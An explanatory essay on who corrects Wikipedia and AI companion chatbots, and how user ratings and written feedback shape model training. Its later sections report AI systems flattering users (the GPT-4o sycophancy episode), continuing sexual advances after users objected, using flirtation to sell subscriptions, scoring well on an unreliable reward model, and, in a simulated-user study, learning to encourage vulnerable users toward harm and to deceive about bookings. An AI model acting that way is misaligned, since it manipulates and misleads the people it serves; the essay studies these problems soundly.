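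But the same process can also make an edition more biased. Far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. It also had reverts, talk pages and administrators, but these procedures were of little use once dissenting editors had been blocked or had given up.

### The test over Israel and Palestine

Wikipedia's strongest procedures can ban editors from a subject. In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee banned eight editors from the subject of Israel and Palestine for misconduct that included insulting people and misrepresenting sources, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans eight editors, six of them anti-Israel*. Six were on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israel side, according to The Jewish Press' *Wikipedia Bans Eight Editors, Six of Them Anti-Israel* (2025).

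The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, welcomed the action and called on Wikipedia to start undoing these editors' work in the articles. In October 2026 it published a follow-up report, *Damage Done*, arguing that Wikipedia had never done so. Six editors had lost the right to edit on the subject and three had been removed from the site, but nobody had systematically reviewed their edits.

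The ADL's researchers examined one banned account's work on six prominent articles, including "Israel", "Hamas" and "Zionism". Of the 382 edits they could check, 346 (91%) were still in place in August 2026. Daniel Edelson of the Israeli news site ynet (2026) points out that this doesn't show that each of those edits was wrong. To interpret the figure, it would also help to know the survival rates for ordinary editors and for the two banned pro-Israel editors on the same pages. These articles are among the most closely watched on Wikipedia. Opponents may have examined a surviving edit and accepted it, tried to remove it and failed, or never looked at it.

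The ADL's individual examples are easier to judge than its percentage. Three days after the attack of 7 October 2023, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, use of human shields and human rights abuses from the main article to a separate one, "Criticism of Hamas". According to Edelson, the main article was then getting close to a million views a day and the separate one only thousands. No fact disappeared from Wikipedia, and an editor could defend the move as routine maintenance of a long page, but it had a large effect on what most people read. In November 2023 the banned account whose edits the ADL counted also cut about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war, including descriptions and sources for atrocities committed during the attack.

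The ban did not reverse such changes, and the procedure did not require it to. Wikipedia's edit warring policy lets editors freely revert what a banned person does in violation of a ban, but this does not cover edits made before the ban. To restore the missing passages, somebody would have to make a new edit and defend it against anyone who objected, starting the procedure again. This protects good work by people who later misbehaved, which is surely most of the work on some pages. It also means that a persistent editor's changes can last even if the committee eventually removes that editor. Shlomit Aharoni Lir, a researcher who has accused Wikipedia of bias against Israel, made a similar point to JNS about two later bans.

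Coordinated editing by the group that the ADL identified in March 2025 fell by about 95%, according to Israel National News (2026). The ADL attributes the fall to pressure from Congress, the federal government and platforms after it published its findings. But the committee had banned several of the group a few weeks before publication, so the effects of the bans and the pressure are hard to separate. The ADL now counts 19 active accounts that it considers biased, 11 of them new to its list. Those 11 had made the latest edit on roughly 60% of 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. The ADL treats this as having the last word, but it's weak evidence for that, since the latest edit to a long article may have changed only punctuation.

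The introduction to "Zionism" is a better example of how editors can hold a position. It describes the movement as having sought a state with as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. Editors disagreed about this wording, and in February 2025 they suspended discussion of it for a year. The suspension has ended, and Edelson reports that the main wording has survived. Such a pause spares volunteers from repeating the same argument every week, but anyone who came to the page with a new source that year had to wait for discussion to reopen.

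The ADL has a stake in this dispute beyond its general mission. In June 2024 Wikipedia's editors rated it "generally unreliable" as a source on Israel and Palestine, as Elia-Shalev reports in *ADL faces Wikipedia ban over reliability concerns on Israel and antisemitism*. More than 40 Jewish organisations protested to the Wikimedia Foundation, according to Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024). The ADL says that several of the banned editors had led the campaign against it, so it is criticising people who helped to damage its standing. That is a reason to check its choice of examples, although readers can verify its claims about deletions in the public page histories.

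The Foundation has rejected similar accusations before, calling the claims of bias in a 2024 World Jewish Congress report by Lir unsubstantiated. That report also complained that anonymous administrators conceal their decisions, and a writer for The Signpost (2024) replied that Wikipedia keeps public logs of its edits, discussions and administrative actions. The logs are a strong answer to a charge of secrecy, but they don't answer the ADL's later complaint that nobody has gone through the banned editors' work even though everybody can see it.

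Others accuse the ADL itself of distorting Wikipedia. In November, the activist group Tech for Palestine published *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), which describes an ADL campaign to pressure the Foundation through members of Congress and the threat of losing its tax status. The group also has an interest in the dispute. According to The Jerusalem Post, a blog critical of Wikipedia alleged that a banned editor had coordinated edits on the group's Discord server.

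The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026) reports that the ADL wants the Foundation to verify the identities of people who edit on sensitive subjects and to end anonymous editing there. This might expose some coordinated accounts, but it would also keep out people who can't safely give their names. McGrady notes that some governments have arrested and imprisoned Wikipedia's volunteers. The ADL acknowledged in its 2025 report that volunteers, not the Foundation, decide what articles contain. An audit by the Foundation would therefore introduce a new kind of power on Wikipedia, not just enforce an existing rule.

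### People who never join the argument

All of these procedures depend on people who choose to take part. A revert requires someone who notices the edit and objects to it. A closer weighs the arguments that participants made and can't add one they didn't think of. Even the Arbitration Committee waits for someone to bring a case.

The reliance on sources partly offsets this. A closer is supposed to judge arguments rather than count votes, so one editor with a good book can win a point for people who have never edited Wikipedia. The chemist's biography might gain its sentence about the supervisor even if every participant in the discussion were a man. This is an advantage over voting, where a group that stays away has no influence. But it works only if someone has published the evidence and someone in the discussion knows of it and is willing to spend a month arguing.

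Rules that protect discussions from manipulation also limit who can take part. An account must be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits before it can edit articles on Israel and Palestine, according to Jewish Journal. This makes it tedious to create false accounts in bulk, but it also excludes a Gazan nurse or an Israeli survivor who wants to fix a single mistake.

Wikipedia also forbids canvassing, which means recruiting people likely to take one side. In June 2026 editors banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, after deciding that he had asked followers outside Wikipedia to influence its content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*). Sanger denies canvassing and told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'*, that the initiative was meant to protect "currently disfavoured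 views and groups".

Without a rule against canvassing, whoever had the most followers could win any discussion. Editors may still post a neutral notice about a dispute where other editors will see it. This can bring in people with different opinions, but most of them will already be regular editors. If a group is missing from Wikipedia altogether, these notices are unlikely to reach it, and an appeal addressed only to that group could count as canvassing.

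## Who corrects AI companions, and what they object to

A companion app's feedback log belongs to the company, so researchers can't count the users who submit corrections the way they can count Wikipedia's editors from its public page histories. They have mostly studied people who complain publicly.

Fan and colleagues searched Reddit, TikTok and five Chinese platforms for posts that combined the name of a companion app with a word such as "misogyny", "homophobia" or "classism". They chose 77 complaints that described an incident clearly and had started a lot of discussion. They then wrote to people who had posted complaints and tried to correct their companions, and interviewed 20 of them for one to two hours each. The interviewees were 11 women, 6 men and 3 nonbinary people, aged 18 to 38. Half lived in China and a quarter in the United States. All had used companions for at least five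 hours a week for more than six months.

The researchers chose posts and people that would give them detailed and varied accounts, so we can't use their counts to estimate how common anything is among users. They were unlikely to select a complaint that nobody answered, and a person who deleted the app after the first insult could not qualify for an interview.

### What people complain about

Fan and colleagues found six kinds of discriminatory statement. Misogyny came up in 48 of the 77 posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30, with at least one post counted under both. The other four concerned appearance, disability, race, and money or class.

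A transgender user described a wonderful reply that used the wrong gender. Another user found that characters were friendly towards a fat character at first but later insulted it. A third introduced a character who walked with crutches, and the companion threw the crutches out of the window during an argument. One man courted a companion who turned him down for being poor. When he typed that years had passed and he was now a billionaire, she declared her love.

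All 20 interviewees, including the men, mentioned discrimination against women. But the list of six prejudices partly reflects the researchers' search terms, so a prejudice they didn't search for could easily be missing.

A second study, *Minion* (Fan, Su and colleagues, 2024), looked beyond discrimination to any clash of values that users found harmful. It collected 146 complaints from six of the same platforms and sorted them using Schwartz's theory of basic values, a psychological scheme with ten types. The largest group, 37 complaints, fell under universalism, which covers tolerance and equal treatment, and often described discrimination or exclusion. Another 25 concerned broken social norms, such as a character ignoring a refusal, and 23 concerned power. In 21, the companion had neglected somebody's safety. For example, one user, playing an injured patient, said they were about to pass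 out, and the nurse character told them not to worry.

The two studies share several authors and much of their search method, and may share some posts, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. In the Minion study, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that public complaints probably over-represent intense or memorable conflicts. Users may never post about milder problems, such as a companion that keeps assuming they do all the cooking.

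### Which objections leave a record

Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies that interviewees used against discriminatory statements. The first combined two different actions, backtracking, which erases part of the conversation, and replacing a reply by regenerating or rewriting it. The interviews covered what users did, but how a company builds its training data determines what it could train on afterwards.

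| What users did | Interviewees, out of 20 | What the company could train on |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracked | 6 | Little, since the exchange has gone from the chat and the user gave no reason |
| Regenerated or rewrote the reply | 6 | Two replies to compare, or an example of a better one |
| Gave a low rating | 9 | A label on one reply, sometimes with a comment |
| Reasoned or preached | 11 | An objection somewhere in the transcript |
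| Persuaded gently | 6 | A friendly conversation that may not look like a complaint |
| Expressed anger | 7 | An objection somewhere in the transcript |
| Changed the character's settings | 8 | A new character description, but no judgement of a reply |
| Stepped outside the role-play | At least 4 | An objection, often in a recognisable format |

The most popular strategy, reasoning with the companion, is one of the harder ones to use for training. Seven of the 20 reported never rating, regenerating or rewriting a response, so any record of their objections would be only in the transcripts.

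Objections made outside the role-play are few but promising. Role-players write "OOC", for "out of character", in brackets when they want to speak as themselves. One interviewee used it to ask a companion not to repeat discriminatory statements and to return to the story. A program could easily find such messages, and they make it clear that the user, rather than their character, is objecting.

In the paper's list of participants, five of the six men gave low ratings, but only three of the 11 women and one of the three nonbinary people did. Five women and one nonbinary person used backtracking, but no men did. With 20 hand-picked people, these differences could easily be chance, and some participants may have rated replies without mentioning it. A company that trained only on this group's ratings would learn mostly from men, although most of the group were women.

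People's ideas about how companions work seemed to affect what they did. All 20 interviewees at times saw the companion as a baby that its users bring up, and some worried that badly behaved users were corrupting it. Seventeen also saw it as a machine with faulty data or design. One man who gave low ratings said that a companion learns from everybody, so if good users keep improving it, others will benefit. Wikipedia editors can have a similar public spirit, but unlike him, they can check whether their changes lasted.

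### Fault or fiction?

Eleven interviewees saw companions as cosplayers, performers who imitate a character and bring that character's prejudices with them. This makes some corrections hard to interpret. One woman said she changed a character's settings if its remarks made her uncomfortable, but when she wanted to chat with a playboy, she generally didn't mind certain prejudices and found them fitting and quite interesting. Another woman's companion played a man from Chinese history who kept praising the traditional duties of wives, and she wasn't sure whether she should teach an ancient man about gender equality.

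A user may give a role-play reply a low rating because it was demeaning, because the character would never have said it, or just because the story had become dull. A missing rating is no clearer, since a user who doesn't rate a sexist line may have enjoyed it as fiction or disliked it and carried on.

Knowing which character the user had chosen would help, but not always. In two cases, the realism of the companion's reply was part of the harm. One man wanted to experience being rich, so he started a romance with a "rich lady". When he asked what she thought of poor people, her harsh answer suited her character perfectly, but it hurt him because he was poor himself. Another interviewee went to a companion for comfort just after being bullied at school, but it mocked her in the same way the bullies had.

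The Minion study kept only posts whose writers presented the conflict as distressing or unacceptable, and left out those about playful disagreement. This filter works because people explain themselves in posts, but a one-star rating comes with no explanation. A company that trains its model to avoid every badly rated line may take villain and playboy characters away from the users who want them. If it instead excuses anything that is in character, the rich lady character's contempt for the poor will stay.

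### Complaints that ratings did not settle

App-store reviews come from a wider range of users than interviews do, including people who are quitting the app. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (*AI-induced sexual harassment*, 2025) began with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and used software to select the 35,105 with negative sentiment. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800.

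That is about 2.3% of the negative reviews, but the true share could be higher. The human readers checked everything the model flagged but only a small sample of the rest. The length limit also removed the longest reviews, which may have contained some of the most detailed complaints.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said the chatbot kept making advances after they had objected. In 85, the app's own safety measures had failed. Some users had repeatedly downvoted the advances, typed "stop", or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", and the chatbot still made them. Another 93 complained that the chatbot used flirtation to sell subscriptions, for instance by sending a blurred picture that users had to pay to see.

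The timing of harassment complaints suggests that product decisions mattered more than individual ratings. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of reviews in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features early in 2023. Users who downvoted individual advances before then may have been trying to correct behavior that the company had partly designed.

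A review is also a poor training signal because it rarely identifies the reply that caused offence. Google Play reviews don't give the writer's age or gender, so Namvarpour and colleagues could not compare groups of users, though the writers of 21 reviews said they were minors.

### Are the correctors mostly women?

Fan and colleagues write that most complaints about discrimination by AI companions come from women, and suggest that women are more sensitive to it because they are more often its targets. If so, the skew may be the opposite of Wikipedia's, where about four in five editors are men. But the researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the many posts about misogyny, and don't report how many of the 77 posts women wrote. Their interviews can't show whether women complain more either, because they tried to balance the genders of their interviewees.

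To know whether women are over-represented among correctors, we also need to know who uses companions. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika's main users were young men, and warn that a chatbot trained on such users' feedback may serve other groups badly. Newer samples are older and include more women. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited 101 regular Replika users through social media and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 43% were women, and the average age was 39. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) surveyed 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially. They were about evenly split by sex, and their ages ranged from 19 to 76, with an average of 38.

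Both samples also consist of self-selected volunteers, but they make it doubtful that companion users are mostly young men, at least in Britain and the United States. Fan and colleagues' interviewees averaged 26, about 12 years younger than either sample. The interviewees were probably heavier users as well. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which reanalyses the survey of 467 people, reports an average of about 5.5 hours a week, but hours varied so much that a few very heavy users must have raised the average. The typical person probably spent less than the five hours that Fan and colleagues required. Neither sample covers China, where half of the interviewees lived.

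Surveys of the general public find many more occasional users. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 44% used one at least weekly. These figures are probably too high for the UK as a whole. The respondents also came from Prolific, and 93% of them had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite.

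Many people also find companionship in chatbots not designed for it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The odds of doing so fell gradually, by about 2% for each year of age. Most of these users used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a log from a dedicated companion app leaves out most people who use AI in this way.

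### How identity affects judgements of harm

Research on user-driven auditing gives a reason to expect that users who submit corrections differ from other users. In an algorithm audit, people test a system for harmful behavior. Experts usually do this, but *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that they may lack the cultural knowledge or experience to know where to look. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that ordinary users can find harms that experts miss, because they have experienced similar treatment and use the system in the settings where it does harm.

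Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, measured how much identity matters. They showed 2,179 Americans pages of image search results and asked how harmful any bias in them was. Each participant saw three pages that earlier research had identified as biased: one of either doctors or professors, showing only men; one of either weddings or romantic couples, showing only heterosexual couples; and one of either babies or chief executives, showing only white people. Each also saw a page of trees or flowers as a neutral comparison.

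Among people of marginalised genders, a category that includes women, 69.1% rated the doctors or professors as at least somewhat harmful, compared with 45.2% of other participants. They also gave the other two pairs higher harm ratings. After adjusting for other characteristics, their odds of giving a more severe rating were about 1.6 to 1.9 times those of other participants. People of marginalised sexual orientations also gave higher harm ratings to all three pairs.

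Race did not follow this pattern. People of marginalised races were no more likely than white participants to give severe ratings to the babies or chief executives, and slightly less likely to give them to the heterosexual couples. Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why, but speculate that publicity about discrimination has made people of all races more sensitive to it. A company therefore can't assume that the people affected by a bias will always object to it more strongly than others do.

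The experiment measured how people judge a bias when asked about it, which is easier than noticing one in the middle of a conversation and then reporting it. An insult from a companion is also more personal than an image search. But the results suggest roughly how far an unbalanced group of correctors could move a rating.

If half of an app's users judged a reply as the participants of marginalised genders judged the doctors and professors, and the other half judged it as the remaining participants did, about 57% of all users would call it harmful. If the first group supplied 80% of the ratings and its raters were typical of it, the figure would rise to 64%, a fairly small error of about seven percentage points. Users' greater readiness to rate what offends them can distort the figure far more. The gender of the correctors may therefore matter less than how they differ from people of the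 same gender who don't submit corrections.

### What correcting costs

The second half of the Minion study tested Minion, a Chrome extension that adds a "HELP" button to two companion services, Character.AI and Talkie. When a user presses the button, a language model suggests four replies to the companion, such as a compromise, an appeal to rules or a threat to leave. Over one week, 22 experienced users, 12 of them women, tried the extension on companions that the researchers had set up to reproduce conflicts from real complaints.

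Participants completed 274 conversations and used the tool 919 times. They judged that they had resolved 94% of the conflicts, all but 16. A conflict was supposed to count as resolved if the companion, at least for the time being, changed its behaviour, apologised and showed respect for the participant's values. In 10 of the 16 failures, the companion held on to an extreme or controlling position, and half of those involved contempt for poorer people. In two others, the platform's filter blocked the companion's replies while the participant was still trying to resolve the conflict.

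The length of the conversations is more informative than the success rate. Conversations averaged about 24 turns, counting each side separately, so a participant typically sent around 12 messages to get a concession from one character in one chat. The researchers paid $2 per conversation. Ordinary users who correct a companion are unpaid, and may have to start again when it repeats the remark.

Users may also be fond of the companion they are correcting. Two of the people Fan and colleagues interviewed had argued for hours without success and suffered for it, and one said she ended up mentally and physically exhausted. Another finally prevailed after losing her temper, and was still indignant. Even the quick methods can hurt. One woman compared backtracking to making a boyfriend forget several months together because of something he had said in anger.

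Attachment seems to be part of why these people keep correcting their companions. One interviewee knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't give up the happy memories in it. A less attached user might leave, as some of the Replika reviewers did. Correctors may therefore be both unusually attached to their companions and unusually bothered by what the companions say. A company that knows only their age and gender could not adjust for either.

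Fan and colleagues warn that leaving correction to users favours people with more technical knowledge or emotional resources. They add that long exposure to biased replies may make people less sensitive to the bias. If so, long-term users could complain less even though the companion is no better, and the company might mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement.

Kingsley and colleagues propose sharing the work of reporting harm with allies, people outside an affected group who also tend to recognise the harm. In their experiment, participants with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations gave more severe ratings, whatever their own identity. Having friends or relatives of marginalised races made no clear difference, so there is less evidence that allies could take over reporting racism.

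## What models learn from volunteer ratings and corrections

Companies rarely explain how they train on their users' reactions. For companion chatbots, the fullest public account comes from Meta. Nie and colleagues built the models behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they describe 15 versions developed from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of these followed the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those eight increased users' engagement in week-long tests.

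The whole project aimed to increase engagement. The team measured its breadth, roughly the share of days in a week that the average user was active, and its depth, the amount of activity among active users. They also tracked features of the replies, such as emojis, preachy tone and unnecessary refusals, but listed no measure of demeaning remarks. Separate safety classifiers screen the characters and conversations. A rise in engagement therefore isn't evidence that the characters became more or less sexist.

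### Predicting who will press the button

Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a "love" emoji, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write feedback. They ended up using only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up, which were the most reliable. This excluded the thumbs down and the written feedback, the two signals most like a correction.

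A model trained on thumbs-up ratings predicts how often users will press the button, which can differ from how many like the reply. The chance of a thumbs up is the share of users who like a reply times the share of those users who press the button. Suppose 60% of users like a polite reply and 2% of them press the button, while 30% like a crude reply and 5% of them press it. The crude reply gets a thumbs up from 1.5% of users and the polite one from 1.2%, so the crude reply scores higher even though half as many people like it.

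The team found four biases in these predictions. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a character's clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when characters say thank you and good night, which rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the activity alone, regardless of the reply's quality. Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

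These biases come from when people rate, so they are separate from the skew in who rates. Even if every user were equally likely to press the button at some point, the ratings would still come disproportionately from goodbyes and final answers, and giving some users more weight than others can't correct that.

Most of the reward in Meta's training came from hired annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Before releasing a version, the team used a reward model to compare its replies with those of the previous version. A successful version usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on conversations from real users. Version 12 won 70.7% of them, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testers. When the team tested it on the public, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 used far more emojis than most earlier versions.

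Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for 60%. They don't say that they trained version 12 on thumbs ratings, so its failure wasn't a direct test of user ratings. But they cite it, along with the four biases, as a reason to keep the user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. They use those models only to provide extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the next version to imitate.

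Annotators also disagree with one another. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy at predicting one randomly chosen person's label stayed near 59%. The team recommends testing reward models on unanimous pairs because the results are more stable. This makes sense for measuring progress, but if women and men judge a remark differently, a mixed group of three will seldom be unanimous about it, so a test on unanimous pairs would tend to leave such remarks out.

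Users can also influence a model without rating anything. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model imitated the conversations it was training on. They tested only emojis, but sexist banter in users' chats could plausibly spread in the same way. The team also skewed its training data by picking the conversations with the lowest average scores, in order to work on the model's weaknesses. Role-play and romance then appeared four times as often as they should have.

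### Pleasing the people who rate

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

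OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback." Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

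The evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without them, and it reported no such comparison.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. These user trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was good enough. If the people who rate replies prefer agreeable ones, a trial that relies on their ratings will not show that a model has become too agreeable.

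Two older chatbots are better-known warnings about learning from the public. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, advertising that it would get smarter through conversation. The company withdrew it less than a day later, after users had worked together to make it post racist and sexist messages, some of which they had told it to repeat. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, let people rate its messages and say what was wrong with them. It soon repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, before Meta had retrained it on any ratings, so those remarks are weak evidence of what a model learns from feedback.

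Tay's case also involved a coordinated attack, whereas GPT-4o may have started flattering users simply because ordinary users rewarded replies they liked. A company can look for trolls and discard their ratings, as Meta's researchers planned to do with BlenderBot 3, but it can't discard the ratings of everyone who likes compliments.

A model may also learn to please different users in different ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. Their method learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In some conversations, a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as returning to drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background information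 described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of all users, and even when the background information did not call them gullible. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

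Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give ratings that a model could exploit. Real vulnerable users might rate less consistently or be harder to recognise. The experiment still shows that a model can learn from a small group's ratings, rather than only from the average, as long as the conversation reveals who belongs to the group.

The same process could limit what corrections achieve. If the people who object to sexist remarks write in recognisable ways, a model could learn to be respectful to them while still making such remarks to everyone else. Complaints would then fall, but shy or inexperienced users would still be insulted. Nobody seems to have tested this with companion chatbots, but a company could by sending the same provocation from accounts with different histories.

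### What written objections add

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked whether the reasons users give in typed objections help in training. They used two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. People contributed to WildChat in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models, and to LMSYS-Chat-1M while trying out and comparing chatbots.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that users gave feedback in more than half of their later messages, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found about 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. A stronger model would probably do better, but a company that extracts objections automatically will favour users who complain in a form its software recognises.

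The messages that led up to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for going along with a request that it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get round the safety rules and used praise as encouragement. A company that rewards a model for earning praise would partly be training it to do what these users want.

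For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned small models on 20,000 rewritten replies of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, a model trained on WildChat replies scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, using the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4. Training on replies to randomly chosen messages, whether or not users had complained, gave a score of 28.7. One explanation the researchers suggest for the drop on WildBench is that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

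In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, the user was trying again and giving some feedback on the previous reply. Only 1.25% were praise, so nearly all written feedback is a request for something better.

Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its replies using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Another model compared the Llama model's new replies with those that ChatGPT had originally given to 100 users whose latest conversations were not in the training data. The Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. It won 46.3% when trained on rewrites made without the feedback, so most of the improvement came from rewriting and about six percentage points from what users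 had said. Ten human judges also preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

Training improved the results by 23.4 points with filtered data but by only 2.5 with unfiltered data. The filter used a reward model to remove rewrites that scored lower than the original reply, along with other low-quality examples. Jin and colleagues attribute the noise in such data to poor prompts, harmful feedback, feedback that contradicts an earlier request, and signals "misaligned with common expectations." Removing harmful feedback is sensible, but a Deaf user's objection to a joke that most people find harmless may also depart from common expectations, and a reward model built from the majority's preferences could discard it.

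They also found that data from 1,268 users, with only a few conversations each, produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This is encouraging for a company with many occasional correctors, and a good reason to cap how much one person can contribute. But the team had kept only users with a long enough history and meaningful feedback, so neither group included people who never give feedback.

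WildChat's users may also want different things than users of companion chatbots do. In a sample of 5,000, 84.5% preferred a serious and formal tone, and 4.9% preferred a casual, friendly and humorous one. A companion chatbot that learned its tone from them would probably disappoint most people looking for a friend.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages without labels, rewrites or a reward model. The model is shown the user's follow-up, and the method calculates how likely the model would then have been to write each word of its original reply. Training makes words more likely if the follow-up raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no and the model answers "YES, water is wet." After the user complains,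 the unnecessary words become less likely.

Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a test of following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on hard mathematics and coding tasks. The gains are mostly small, but they show that follow-up messages can help without a reward model to filter them.

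Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method moves the model towards what the user in the conversation wants. This suits a personal assistant, but it does nothing for people who don't reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in their source had no follow-up message, so the team had to leave them out.

### Is an objection a correction or a preference?

When one user objects to a reply, a company has to decide whether to change the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this decision into training. The system splits each message into parts and sorts them into three categories. A "fix" is something that any valid reply to the request would have needed, such as a correct date. A refinement is optional, such as an analogy from the kitchen. Anything else, such as a request for an unrelated poem,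 has no influence. Fixes change how the model replies by default, while a second component learns when to apply a refinement.

With one model, 19.4% of the parts from real users' messages were fixes, 42.9% were refinements and 37.7% were neither. Separating fixes from refinements gave better results than treating them alike. The full system raised a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score by 3.8 percentage points and its AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5. It helped less on new requests from real users, where the model's win rate over the original replies rose by about one point.

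The judge for that last test was WildReward, a reward model that Peng, Qi and colleagues trained on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat (*WildReward*). Li and colleagues also trained their models on feedback from WildChat, so the test can show that a model pleases more of the kind of people who volunteered for WildChat, but not whether other people would agree with them.

Li and colleagues also checked how often feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. It met all their criteria in 50.4% of tasks with real users and in 97.0% of tasks with simulated ones. Experiments with simulated users, including those of Williams and colleagues, may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

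The three categories are hard to apply to companions. Suppose the user whose companion told her "You're just a woman" was talking to a character written as a playboy. She may regard her objection as a fix, because no reply should demean her. The software might treat it as a refinement that suits her but not other fans of the character, or as neither. In Li and colleagues' system, the original model makes this decision before it learns from the new feedback. Whether her correction reaches other users would then depend on judgements the model had already learned from other people.

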